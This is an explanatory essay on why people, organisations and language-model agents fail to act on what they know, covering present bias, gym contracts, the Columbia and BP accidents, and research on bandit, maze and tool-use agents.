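O'Donoghue and Rabin call people who foresee their present bias sophisticated and people who don't naive. In the exercise example, the naive woman believes every evening that she will go tomorrow. A sophisticated woman with the same β also stays at home today, but she knows that she will do the same tomorrow. She would therefore agree today to a penalty for missing tomorrow's session. Any penalty above 1.2 would make her go, so she would never have to pay it.

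Foresight can help even without a penalty. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, and β is 0.5.

| Saturday | Value of that day's film | How missing the next film looks from that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | No more Saturdays |

A person without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday and loses 3. A naive person always prefers to write it next week, and ends up missing the best film. A sophisticated person puts it off once. On the second Saturday, she realises that if she waits, she will put it off again on the third and miss the film worth 13. She counts that future loss as 6.5, which is more than the 5 she would lose now, so she writes the report.

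If the pleasure comes first, foresight can make things worse. Suppose the same person has a coupon for just one of the four films. The naive person waits until the third Saturday and sees the film worth 8. The sophisticated person knows that she would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second she would settle for the film worth 5. Because she knows that too, she uses the coupon on the first Saturday for the film worth 3. An alcoholic who is sure that he will drink by the weekend can reason in the same way and decide to drink on Tuesday.

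Most people seem to be at least partly naive about themselves. Laibson describes an experiment by Anastassia Fedyk in which participants behaved as if their β were 0.82. They estimated other people's β at 0.87, which was nearly right, and their own at 1.03, so they expected to have no present bias.

### Paying for a gym and not going

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, looked for this kind of naivety in ordinary life. They followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs between 1997 and 2001, using billing records and card swipes from each visit. Members could choose a monthly contract that renewed automatically or an annual one that lapsed unless they renewed it. At two of the clubs, anyone could instead buy a ten-visit pass at $10 per visit.

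The researchers examined 866 people who paid more than $70 a month without an employer subsidy. In their first six months, these members went 4.4 times a month on average and paid about $17 a visit. Eighty per cent would have saved money by paying per visit. Over a whole membership, the average monthly member spent $1,423, $614 more than the same visits would have cost with passes.

Members were also slow to cancel. They could do so by sending a note, but on average more than two full months passed between their last visit and the end of their contract, which cost them $187. Members who paid by the month were 17% more likely than annual members to be enrolled after a year, even though they paid extra for the right to leave at any time.

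These people said they wanted to exercise, and they spent money on it. An economist who saw only their contracts would have inferred that they went at least twice a week, roughly double the true figure. The researchers also surveyed 48 people in a Californian shopping mall, who expected to go to the gym 9.5 times on average in the following month. At that rate, a monthly contract would have been good value. But these were different people from the club members, and nobody checked how often they went.

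A sophisticated person might buy a membership deliberately, because free visits would tempt her to go more often. But she wouldn't take months to cancel. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated the delay for someone who would save $1 a day by cancelling but finds cancelling about as much trouble as losing $15. A sophisticated person with a β of 0.8 waits about five days on average, while a naive person with a β of 0.7 waits over 60 days because she always believes she will cancel tomorrow. The members' actual delays were close to the naive person's.

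Forgetfulness could also explain the late cancellations, but not why people chose an expensive contract in the first place. Pressure from sales staff could explain that choice, but members of one health insurance plan still chose monthly contracts that cost them over $10 a visit after the plan had told them they could pay $6. People may also overestimate how efficient they will be, and imagine a future week in which they have time for the gym and for paperwork. The researchers accept this possibility, and it fits everything they found. Such a false belief about themselves needn't involve any present bias. So the study gives strong evidence that people mispredict their own behaviour, but weaker evidence about why.

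### Paying to limit one's own choices

Commitment devices are better evidence that present bias is real. These are arrangements that people enter voluntarily to make a later choice harder or more expensive. Someone with stable preferences has no reason to want one, since it can only remove options or add costs. Laibson's lecture summarises field experiments that offered them:

| People offered the device | What they could agree to | Share who agreed | Effect on everyone offered it |
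|---|---|---|---|
| Clients of a Philippine bank | Savings locked until a chosen date or amount | 28% | Balances up 81% after a year, relative to a control group |
| Smokers | A deposit they lost if they failed a urine test after six months | 11% | Quit rate 3 percentage points higher |
| Workers paid by the piece | Half pay per piece if they missed a target | 35% of the time | Output up 2.3 percentage points |

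The pieceworkers' contract could pay half as much as the ordinary one, but never more. In another study, rickshaw drivers could take either 150 rupees unconditionally or a payment of at most 120 that depended on a breath test. Some chose the second, giving up at least 30 rupees for a reason to stay sober. Forgetfulness doesn't explain that choice well, because a driver who merely forgot his plans would want a reminder rather than a penalty.

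Still, most people in these trials refused. When a study let people stake money on going to the gym at least once every 14 days, 25% of gym members and 6% of non-members accepted. In the experiment with tedious work, 48 of 80 participants accepted a commitment, but they were generally unwilling to pay for it. Some of those who refused may have had no present bias, some may have had it without knowing, and some may have seen the problem but still wanted the freedom to change their plans if they fell ill. Take-up rates alone can't separate these groups.

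Laibson points out the related puzzle that schools, employers and lenders impose many rules that help people with present bias, such as frequent deadlines and fixed monthly repayments, but rarely advertise them. Sophisticated people would look for such rules, and naive people would avoid them. He suggests that people choose employers by how satisfied the existing workers are, so a naive worker can end up with helpful discipline he would never have asked for. This is plausible for jobs, where people can compare experiences, but Laibson doubts that it works for gym memberships or retirement savings.

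### Bargaining between successive selves

People also keep to plans without any outside penalty. To explain how, the psychiatrist George Ainslie treats a person as a series of selves who want different things and have to bargain with each other. These selves take turns, unlike Plato's parts of the soul, which compete at the same moment. Today's self can't force tomorrow's to exercise, but she can treat today's choice as a precedent, since if she stays at home today, she has no reason to expect better of herself tomorrow.

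In the exercise example, going today is worth −1.2 to the woman, and each later session is worth +1.2 to her now. If she thinks that one later session depends on her going today, the total is 0 and she has no reason to prefer either choice. If she thinks that two depend on it, the total is −1.2 + 2.4 = +1.2, and she goes. A rule such as "I exercise every weekday" can therefore get her to go, even though today's session alone still isn't worth the effort to her.

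The bargain is fragile because she can always find a reason why today is an exception. If she decides that skipping on her birthday doesn't predict whether she will skip next week, the later sessions drop out of the sum and the total is −1.2 again. Her future self may also interpret the rule differently. On Ainslie's account, people therefore have a reason to keep a resolution even when breaking it once would do little harm.

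### Which self's values count

Present bias explains why people regret choices that they made with full knowledge. The day after the woman skips the gym, she wishes she had gone, because the effort would be over and she would be enjoying a benefit of 8. Present bias also explains why she might pay to restrict her own choices. But it doesn't establish whether she failed by her own standards, because her values on the day before differ from her values when it is time to go.

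O'Donoghue and Rabin consider calling one outcome better only if none of a person's selves would object to it, but they reject this test because a single self could veto something almost all the others want. They prefer to judge by what the person would want from a distance, giving every day equal weight. By that standard, each session is worth 8 − 6 = 2, and she is wrong to skip it. This seems reasonable for exercise, where every self except today's agrees. It is less obviously right for a woman who always plans in advance to work through the weekend but, when Saturday comes, always prefers to see her children.

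In *Scott Alexander on human decision-making*, Kling considers a man who wakes with a hangover and resolves never to get drunk again, but later, at a party, would rather have another drink. Kling sees no simple answer to whether the man should seek treatment to stop wanting to drink, or whether other people should push him to. A follower of Caplan could say that the resolution only reflected what the man wanted while he had a headache.

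It is also unclear whether β measures values at all. In the economist George Akerlof's model of procrastination, a person's true preferences are her long-run ones, and today's effort merely looks larger than it is. That is close to what Socrates thought about the man with the wine. The woman would behave the same way whether she cared less about tomorrow or cared equally about both days but overestimated today's effort by two-thirds. In the second case, her effort of 6 looks like 10 against a benefit of 8, so she stays at home by mistake.

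Inattention could produce the same record. A woman who sincerely decides each evening to exercise, but doesn't think of it again until the gym has closed, also has a long list of plans and no visits. Inattention could even explain the choice between fruit and chocolate, since someone choosing for next week may not have the taste of chocolate in mind.

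## Why organisations do not act on what their members know

Members of an organisation have to write or talk to one another to pass on what they know, so they often leave a record that helps explain why the organisation didn't act on it, and investigators can sometimes recover the messages. The woman who never gets to the gym leaves no record of whether she forgot or preferred to stay at home. Economists have developed a separate theory of organisations for each kind of explanation. In team theory, everyone wants the same thing, and the difficulty is getting knowledge to whoever needs it. In agency theory, people want different things, so some hide what they know or avoid finding out.

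### A team with one goal

Marschak and Radner (1958) set out the first of these theories in *Economic Theory of Teams*. The economist Theodore Groves explains that the members of a team may base their decisions on different information, but they all share a common goal, so no incentive problem arises.

Suppose a hospital is trying out a new infusion pump. The head nurse on the trial ward can see how the trial is going, and the director decides whether to continue it. A successful trial is worth 10 to the hospital and a failed one is worth nothing. Stopping early is worth 4, because the hospital can spend the money on something else.

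| What the nurse finds | How often | Chance of success | Value of continuing | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 50% | 90% | 9 | 4 |
| Bad news | 30% | 20% | 2 | 4 |
| Terrible news | 20% | 0% | 0 | 4 |

A director who hears nothing will continue the trial, since it has a 51% chance of success and continuing gives an average result of 5.1, compared with 4 for stopping. If she always knows what the nurse knows, she continues only after good news, and the average result is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5. So the nurse's knowledge is worth 6.5 − 5.1 = 1.4 to the hospital.

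If writing, reading and discussing a report costs more than 1.4, the hospital does better without one. The director will then sometimes continue a trial that the nurse knows is likely to fail, although both want what is best for the hospital and neither has made a mistake. If the nurse reports only when the news isn't good, she writes half as many reports, so the hospital benefits as long as each report costs less than 2.8.

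Under this rule, a lost report looks exactly like good news. If each report passes through three people, and each person forwards four out of five, only about half arrive. The gain from the nurse's knowledge then falls from 1.4 to about 0.7, before counting the cost of the reports.

### Members who want different things

Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, divide failures into incentive problems, where people don't want to act in the organisation's interest, and problems of bounded rationality, where they want to but can't work out what to do or make themselves understood. Most of their survey is about incentives, and we can apply one of their models to the hospital if we assume the nurse wants something different.

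The nurse now loses nothing by reporting, but she has championed the pump. Success is worth 10 to both her and the hospital, but stopping early is worth only 1 to her. After bad news, continuing is worth 2 to her, so she recommends that the trial go on. She recommends stopping only after terrible news. The director knows that the nurse is biased but should still follow her advice, because a trial that the nurse recommends continuing has a 64% chance of success. The average result for the hospital is 5.9, compared with 6.5 if the nurse were candid.

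In both versions, the director continues a trial that the nurse knew was in trouble, but the remedies differ. A shorter route for reports would help the team, but it would not make the biased nurse candid, because she can already report without difficulty. She would become candid if the hospital rewarded well-judged early stops enough to make one worth more than 2 to her.

Garicano and Rayo also model a boss who would rather not know. Suppose the nurse is candid again, but the director's bonus depends so heavily on success that stopping is worth only 1 to her. Her superiors will punish her severely if she asks for a report, hears bad news, continues anyway and fails. If she never asks, she can say she didn't know. If she asks, she will stop unless the news is good, which gives her an average of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.0. Not asking gives her 5.1, so she doesn't ask.

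Garicano and Rayo apply this model to the oil company BP, whose Texas City refinery exploded in 2005, killing 15 workers. They draw on an inquiry led by James Baker, which reported that many workers thought some near misses went unreported, partly because people feared blame. The inquiry also wrote that, in an earlier BP accident, cost pressures had discouraged staff from asking the right questions, and that "eventually staff stopped asking". Refinery managers typically stayed in a job for less than two years, so they were unlikely to benefit from long-term investments in safety.

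Garicano and Rayo treat such cases as parables rather than as direct evidence of causes. They chose organisations that had failed, and hindsight can make a failure look more predictable than it was.

### Pfeffer and Sutton's evidence

A few years before the explosion, the management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton presented BP in *The Knowing-Doing Gap* (2000) as one of three organisations that were good at turning knowledge into action. The other two were Barclays Global Investors and New Zealand Post.

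Pfeffer and Sutton mainly argue that companies differ less in what they know about good management than in how much of it they practise. Books, consultants and business schools sell much the same advice to everyone, so a company can't get far ahead of its rivals just by having it. They blame the gap between knowledge and practice on five habits: treating talk about a problem as if it were a solution, following precedent without thinking, frightening people who might bring bad news, measuring the wrong things, and making colleagues compete with one another.

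Both families of explanation apply to these causes. Following precedent is a failure of integration, much like an individual's habit. Fear, bad measures and internal competition are incentive problems, because they make it against a person's own interest to help the organisation. Talking instead of acting could be either, since a meeting may end without anyone having been given the job of acting, or people may have learned that sounding clever gets them promoted.

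The evidence is mostly stories about companies, supported by interviews and other researchers' studies of management practices. The stories make the five causes plausible, but they can't show how common each one is or how much it matters. Pfeffer and Sutton picked their model companies because they seemed successful, and we don't learn how many others followed the same practices and did badly. BP's later history shows how little we can infer from a company's reputation at one moment, though it doesn't prove Pfeffer and Sutton wrong, because a company can be good at sharing advice between business units and bad at hearing about safety problems.

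They also describe a survey in which restaurant managers rated various practices as more important than their own use of them would suggest. This comes closer to measuring the gap, but as with questionnaires about exercise, it is easier to endorse a practice than to adopt it.

### The Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, and all seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck the left wing 82 seconds after launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) uses e-mails, logs and transcripts to reconstruct what people at NASA and its contractors knew during the flight.

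| Date | What people knew or asked for | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Photo analysts saw that something large had hit the wing. No camera had a clear view, so they asked a shuttle manager for pictures of Columbia in orbit. | The manager agreed to explore the idea, but he didn't contact the military until 22 January. |
| 18–19 January | Boeing engineers estimated the size and speed of the debris. Their computer model predicted damage deeper than the heat-resistant tiles. | Engineers discounted the prediction, because the model had exaggerated damage in tests. |
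| 21 January | The team assessing the damage agreed that it needed pictures, and its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, e-mailed a request. | He sent it to managers in his engineering directorate, outside the usual chain of command for the flight. |
| 22 January | Two managers had now asked military contacts about pictures. | Linda Ham, who chaired the flight's management team, could find nobody with an official "requirement" for pictures and stopped the request. |
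| 24 January | The damage team reported that its analysis showed no threat to safety, but that the uncertainties were large. | Ham's team heard a spoken summary without the charts and asked no technical questions. |

Much of this looks like a failure of integration. Ham telephoned several managers to find out who wanted the pictures, but she never asked the damage team, and she later said she hadn't known that it wanted them. When some of the team's engineers heard that there would be no pictures, they thought their own request had been refused, although the decision was partly a response to the photo analysts' request. They also learned that they would have to show a "mandatory" need, which they couldn't do without knowing how serious the damage was, and they wanted the pictures to find that out.

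Other knowledge failed to reach the people who could have used it. Boeing had tested its model on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times as large. The engineer who ran the model had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here. Boeing had just moved this work from California to Houston, and he didn't consult his more experienced colleagues in California. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could show, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had tried to find out how good the pictures would be.

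NASA had also dealt with a similar case in 1988, when debris hit the shuttle Atlantis. Mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. The debris had knocked off a tile, and a thick aluminium plate that happened to lie underneath may have prevented a burn-through. Columbia had no robotic arm on its last flight, but the Board still treated the failure to learn from Atlantis as a sign of poor institutional memory, which is a form of fragmentation in an organisation.

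The Board's findings on the launch schedule point to incentives. NASA had set a deadline of 19 February 2004 for launching a section of the International Space Station, and its headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had come off during another flight. NASA had formally classed every earlier loss of this kind that it had noticed as an anomaly, which engineers had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. It didn't do so this time, and the shuttle flew twice more before the study of the cause was due.

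NASA managers had justified those flights partly on the grounds that foam had never caused dangerous damage. Ham attended the meeting that accepted this reasoning and didn't question it. On 21 January, with Columbia in orbit, she told her boss in an e-mail that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". She was also one of the managers preparing the next launch, which NASA would have had to delay if the reasoning was unsound. The Board concluded that most of her enquiries about the foam concerned that launch rather than Columbia's safety.

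People lower down had reasons to keep quiet too. Rocha wrote in an e-mail that the refusal to seek pictures was "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but didn't send it, because he didn't want to bypass the chain of command. Employees told the Board that nobody at NASA wanted to be the one to say the agency couldn't meet the date.

A third possibility is that managers thought the pictures would be useless. According to notes the Board obtained, Ham said "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". If that had been true, it would have been reasonable not to look, just as the hospital director gains nothing from a report if she will continue the trial whatever it contains. But the Board described a rescue and repair plan that might have brought the crew home. The managers' belief may have been an honest mistake, but it was also convenient for people with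 a schedule to keep, and we can't tell from the records how much that mattered.

Better communication alone might not have saved the crew. On the day she stopped the request, Ham asked whether foam was too light ever to cause dangerous damage. A colleague replied that afternoon that it clearly was not, and listed the panels on the wing's leading edge among the most critical areas. The Board noted that senior managers asked the right question and acknowledged the danger but did little to follow up.

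The failures of integration explain well how the request for pictures got lost, but they don't explain as well why nobody renewed it after that answer. The schedule and the belief that nothing could be done seem more important there. The Board was cautious about motives. It found that the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions, and nothing in its account suggests that any manager thought the crew was in serious danger but put the deadline first. But it concluded that NASA's management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

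### Whether more knowledge helps

Although Columbia's managers had many experts available, adding knowledge may still make organisations act better. The best evidence for this is an experiment in India. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) arranged free consulting for randomly chosen textile plants. All the plants received a month of diagnosis, and the treated plants then received four more months of help carrying out the advice. The treated plants increased their use of 38 standard practices by about 38 percentage points, and the others by about 12. Within a year, the changes had raised productivity by 17%.

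The result partly contradicts Pfeffer and Sutton, because many owners hadn't heard of the practices or hadn't believed they would be profitable. But it also supports them, because plants that received only the diagnosis changed about a third as much as plants that also received help. The experiment covered only 17 firms, and large companies elsewhere may already know more than these owners did.

Laboratory experiments show that groups can fail to use what their members know even when members have little reason to hide it. Researchers give each member different clues, so that the group can find the best option only by pooling them. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 such studies. Groups with split clues were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the clues. The groups with split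 clues also talked far more about what everybody already knew than about what only one person knew. Their members are usually strangers who work together briefly, so a long-established team may do better.

Experts may need authority as well as knowledge. Garicano and Rayo cite a study by Ellul and Yerramilli, who found that banks with stronger risk-management functions held fewer bad loans and took less risk before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks often give this authority to a chief risk officer who reports to the board and is senior enough to overrule other managers. The study can't show that such officers caused the difference, because a cautious bank is more likely to appoint a powerful one.

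Every additional expert also has to coordinate with the others. Five people make 10 pairs, and 50 people make 1,225. Suppose a director's first adviser improves her decisions by 4 points, the second by 2, the third by 1 and the fourth by half a point. Suppose also that each pair in the group, including pairs with the director, takes half a point off the total improvement because they have to reconcile what they know.

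| Advisers | Improvement | Cost of coordination | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

With these figures, the director should stop at two advisers, even though the third and fourth know things the others don't. This may be one reason people in an informal survey by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tended to rank more intelligent organisations as less coherent.

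A hierarchy reduces the number of pairs of people who have to talk, but it loses some kinds of knowledge as information passes upward. Garicano and Rayo cite research by Liberti and Mian on bank loans, which found that lower-level staff relied more on what they knew about a borrower's character, while decisions higher up depended on figures anyone can check, such as revenue and debt.

Leaving decisions to the people with local knowledge has its own drawback. Garicano and Rayo give the example of the FBI, which had long let its field agents run their own investigations. Agents had to divide their time between solving their assigned cases and working with others to find patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. This worked well for fighting crime, but Garicano and Rayo argue that it contributed crucially to the intelligence failure before the attacks of 11 September 2001. More agents would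 have brought in more leads, but each would still have had his own cases to solve.

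## Where language-model agents lose the link between knowing and acting

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads a description of its situation, usually writes some reasoning, and names an action. The Columbia investigators had to rely on what people happened to write down at the time, but researchers studying these agents can repeat the same decision many times, change one sentence of the reasoning to see whether the action changes, and measure activity inside the network. This lets them look for the point at which a correct belief stops affecting the choice.

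### Correct sums and the wrong button

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) gave language models a text version of a multi-armed bandit. The model faces, say, ten coloured buttons. Each gives a random reward that varies around that button's average, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. If it keeps pressing the best button it has found, it may never discover a better one, but trying an unfamiliar button may bring a smaller reward.

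A well-known rule for this problem, the upper confidence bound, scores every button and presses the one with the highest score. A standard version is:

score(a) = average payment from a + √(2 × ln t ÷ N(a))

Here t is the number of presses so far and N(a) is how many of them went to button a. The second term is larger for buttons that have been pressed less often, and a button with no presses gets an infinite score. Suppose the model has pressed green 12 times for an average of 0.5 and blue 4 times for an average of 0.2, and has never pressed red. Green scores 1.18 and blue scores 1.38, but the model should press red under this rule because red's score is infinite.

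The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. They report that it calculated the right button in 87% of decisions, but it both calculated and pressed the right button in only 22%. In another 58%, it calculated the right button but pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried (blue, in the example), which the researchers call a greedy choice.

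The paper also describes the 58% as a share of the correct calculations, but its own breakdown gives a different figure. There, the calculation was correct in 90% of decisions, and 64% of those decisions ended in a greedy choice. If other wrong buttons are included, about three-quarters of the correct calculations were followed by a choice that didn't match them.

This looks much like goal neglect. Duncan's participants could state a rule that they weren't following, and Gemma had applied the rule a few lines before departing from it. But the departures didn't always reduce its earnings. In games with 20 buttons, where the rule uses 20 of the 50 presses to try each button once, the larger Gemma models did better than the rule when they chose in their own way. The experiment therefore shows that the model failed to follow a procedure it had carried out correctly in writing, but not that it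 necessarily earned less as a result.

### Greediness, frequency bias and training

Schmied and colleagues use "greediness" more generally to mean sticking with the best of the few actions tried so far. With ten buttons, the two larger models they tested tried only six or seven of them in 50 presses, and the smallest tried four. When the models had to choose without writing any reasoning, they tried about a quarter of the buttons.

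Frequency bias is a tendency to repeat whichever action appears most often in the record, even if it brings little reward. To measure it, the researchers wrote histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times in a row. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, while the 27-billion model did so 14% of the time. Unlike a rat's habit, which depends on pellets the rat once wanted, the small model's repetition extended to actions that had never brought much reward. The researchers think this tendency may be left over from the model's original training on text.

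They then trained the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning. A model wrote out its reasoning, pressed a button and received a payment, and the training made reasoning that led to higher payments more likely. After 30,000 updates, both models earned closer to what perfect play would have earned. The smaller one also tried 12% more of the buttons. When the history contained few repetitions, it chose the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70%, but its bias toward that action remained strong when there were many repetitions.

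Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. That is plausible, but their main results after training cover exploration, repetition and rewards. They measured the gap by comparing a model's calculations with its choices, and they did this in the 27-billion-parameter model, which they didn't train.

Simpler changes also helped. A 1-point bonus during training for pressing a new button raised the share of buttons the small model tried from 50% to 70%. Performance improved greatly when the researchers had every button pressed once at the start, because the models chose well once they had seen each button's reward. This counts against the idea that the models were pursuing something other than reward. They failed because they didn't try enough buttons to find the best one.

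### Splitting a mistake in two

Gemma's beliefs were easy to read because it had written down its scores. Okcu and colleagues tried to measure beliefs and values inside their maze agent, which walked into walls that it could correctly describe. They recorded 3,194 decisions over 200 runs through a nine-by-nine maze.

The researchers estimated the agent's beliefs using probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some fact, such as whether the agent is carrying the key, from the numbers inside the network. Together the probes gave a probability for each of the 142 states the maze could be in.

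To estimate values they worked backwards from the agent's choices, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for the values that make the observed choices most likely, on the assumption that the agent picks better moves more often:

P(a) = e^g(a) ÷ Σ e^g(a′), summed over the four possible moves a′

Here g(a) is the value of the position that move a leads to. If one move leads to a position worth 2 and the other three lead to positions worth 0, the formula predicts that the agent will choose the better move 71% of the time.

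The researchers could then ask how much value each move lost compared with the best move from the agent's true position, averaged over the positions it might be in. They split this expected regret into two parts:

R = max E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)]

I = E[max g(a′)] − max E[g(a′)]

E means the average over possible positions, weighted by the estimated belief, and max picks the best move. R is the belief-action gap, which was 6 points in the umbrella example. I is the value of knowing the position for certain, like the 0.3 points lost in that example by not knowing the weather.

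Suppose the probes give a 75% chance that the agent is at A and a 25% chance that it is at B, and only two of its moves are worth considering.

| Move | Value at A | Value at B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Up | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |

The agent moves up, which averages 1.25, when moving right would average 3, so R is 1.75. An agent that knew its position would go right at A and up at B and average 3.5, so I is 0.5 and the total regret is 2.25. Suppose the agent then reasons and moves right, but the probabilities from the probes are now 50% each for A and B. Right averages 2 and is still the better move, so R falls to 0. An agent that knew its position would now average 3, so I rises to 1.

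The same pattern appeared more weakly in the experiment. R averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it reasoned, a fall of 43%. Over the same decisions, I rose from 0.214 to 0.314, so total regret fell by only 15%. In states that were not in the probes' training data, total regret barely fell, from 0.700 to 0.670. Taken at face value, these results indicate that reasoning helped the agent act on its picture of the maze but did not make that picture more accurate.

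This result calls for some caution. In states left out of the fitting, the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves after reasoning and 29.2% before it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. If the inferred values are wrong, a move that served the agent's real values perfectly will show up as a gap. The method did much better on the moves of a perfect planner, so it can find a consistent pattern where one exists. The agent may have had no such pattern, or one that the formula can't express.

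The measure is also partly circular. R counts departures from values that the researchers inferred from the agent's own choices, so it tends to shrink whenever those choices become more regular, whatever the reason. The researchers also fitted separate sets of values for moves made before and after reasoning, so the two figures for R count departures from different values.

The rise in I is doubtful too. After reasoning, the position probe identified the exact cell only 13.1% of the time, down from 34.8%. But the whole maze was still in the prompt, where the network could access it again. The probe read from the last few words of the reasoning, and the network may store position information elsewhere.

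### Losing the right move while keeping the facts

Okcu and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by interrupting the model's reasoning at 98,310 points across 1,276 decisions and making it choose a move immediately. Its choice changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

For some decisions, the researchers also asked the model six questions about the current state of the maze at each point. The model's preferred move changed 682 times in these decisions, but at least one answer changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. The model switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases it still answered all six questions correctly.

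So the model often failed to choose the right move even though it still knew those facts. But a person can know where every wall is and still have trouble finding the way out. Some of these 66 errors are probably like Schwarz's chess blunder, in which he had the facts but had not worked out what followed from them. The collisions with walls are harder to explain this way, since one fact was enough to rule out the move.

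To test what controls the move, the researchers then cut the model's reasoning off partway and added one sentence claiming that its second choice was correct. When the model had assigned a probability below 70% to the move it was going to make, it always switched to the suggested move. Even at 95% or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed its preference in fewer than one case in ten.

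Changing the activity inside the network had far less effect. Okcu and colleagues chose a place in the network where they could predict fairly well how settled the model's decision was, and pushed the activity there in a direction associated with a particular move. The agent made that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as when they pushed in a random direction. Replacing all the activity over the last 12 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) with activity from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases.

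### When an agent should reach for a calculator

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, used probes on the more practical decision of when to use a calculator or search engine. The right choice depends on how well the agent does without the tool, so they asked each model each question ten times with no tool. If the model answered wrong even once, they counted the tool as necessary for that model on that question. Then they supplied the tool and recorded whether the model called it.

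One study tested four models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters on 4,000 sums and 817 factual questions. Mismatches made up 26.5% to 54.0% of the decisions about sums and 30.8% to 41.8% of the decisions about facts. The errors went both ways. On sums, Llama-3.2-3B failed to call a calculator it needed in 39.0% of cases. Qwen3-8B rarely made that mistake, but it called the calculator without needing it in 38.2% of cases.

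The second kind of mismatch may not be a mistake. A model that gets a particular sum right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row. If it did, the researchers would say it needs no calculator. But if a wrong answer loses 1 point and a call to a reliable calculator loses 0.02, calling is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 2%, as it is here. Qwen3-8B's calls look wasteful only if the penalty for each call is large.

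To find out where the mismatches arose, the researchers trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call it. Both worked reasonably well on sums, though the first was weaker on facts. They traced each question through both stages, from the need for the tool to the decision to call it, in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In most mismatches, the first probe correctly predicted whether the tool was needed, but the model did the opposite. This happened even when the probe's prediction was very confident.

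For each quantity, the probes also gave a direction in the space of the network's activity. At the last layer and last token before the answer, where the network selects its next word, the two directions were almost at right angles. To see why that might matter, suppose the activity were just two numbers, the first representing the need for a tool and the second driving the call. At (3, −2), the need is clear, but the model doesn't call the tool. Raising the first number to 30 makes the need easier for a probe to detect, but the model still doesn't call the tool.

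But two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. An earlier layer could also have set the second number based on the need, which would connect the two. The geometry is therefore compatible with a break between recognising and acting, but doesn't establish one.

### Why a network may not use what a probe can find

A probe shows that information is present somewhere in the network in a form that a simple classifier can pick up, but the rest of the network may never use it. Similarly, an auditor with access to the hospital's files could have learned from the nurses' log that the pumps gave false alarms, even if the purchasing office had never taken this into account.

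The probe may also contain knowledge that the model lacks. Long sums are harder than short ones, and any network that has read a sum represents something about its length. A probe trained on thousands of examples can learn that this model tends to fail on long sums, even though the model itself may not connect length with failure. Cheng and colleagues note that the need for a tool was easier to detect for sums, where difficulty is visible on the surface, than for factual questions.

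The models showed less knowledge when asked directly. Cheng and colleagues asked them whether a tool was necessary, yes or no, and the answers bore little relation to the real need. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the four models scored between 0.07 and 0.23 on sums. So even by a modest standard of knowledge, they mostly didn't know when they needed a tool.

The surest way to learn whether a network uses some information is to change that information and see what happens. When Cheng and colleagues pushed the activity along the direction for calling, they corrected between 66% and 100% of the mistaken decisions, so that direction does take part in the choice. They didn't try the same with the direction for need, arguing that no output shows what a model recognises internally. They could still have checked whether pushing along it changed the calls, and finding no effect would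 have strengthened their case.

Even if editing a fact inside a network doesn't change what the agent does, the agent may still be acting on that fact. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty in their own results. The network may hold the fact in several places, or in a form that the edit doesn't reach.

The models' internal activity held information that would have improved their decisions, whether or not that counts as knowledge. Cheng and colleagues used the first probe's output to control calls, forcing a call when the probe detected a need and blocking it otherwise. On new sums, mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On factual questions, they fell by between a third and a half.

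### Naming the trouble and paying too much for it

All these models are small by current standards. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested four much more capable ones in July 2026 on a longer task. The agent manages the stock of an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six things can go wrong that the agent can't see directly, including a blocked port, a failing supplier and a surge in demand. Each week the agent sees noisy symptoms, such as how long ships are waiting to dock, writes down what it thinks is happening, and places an order. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and takes one, and each sale missed for lack of stock costs $20.

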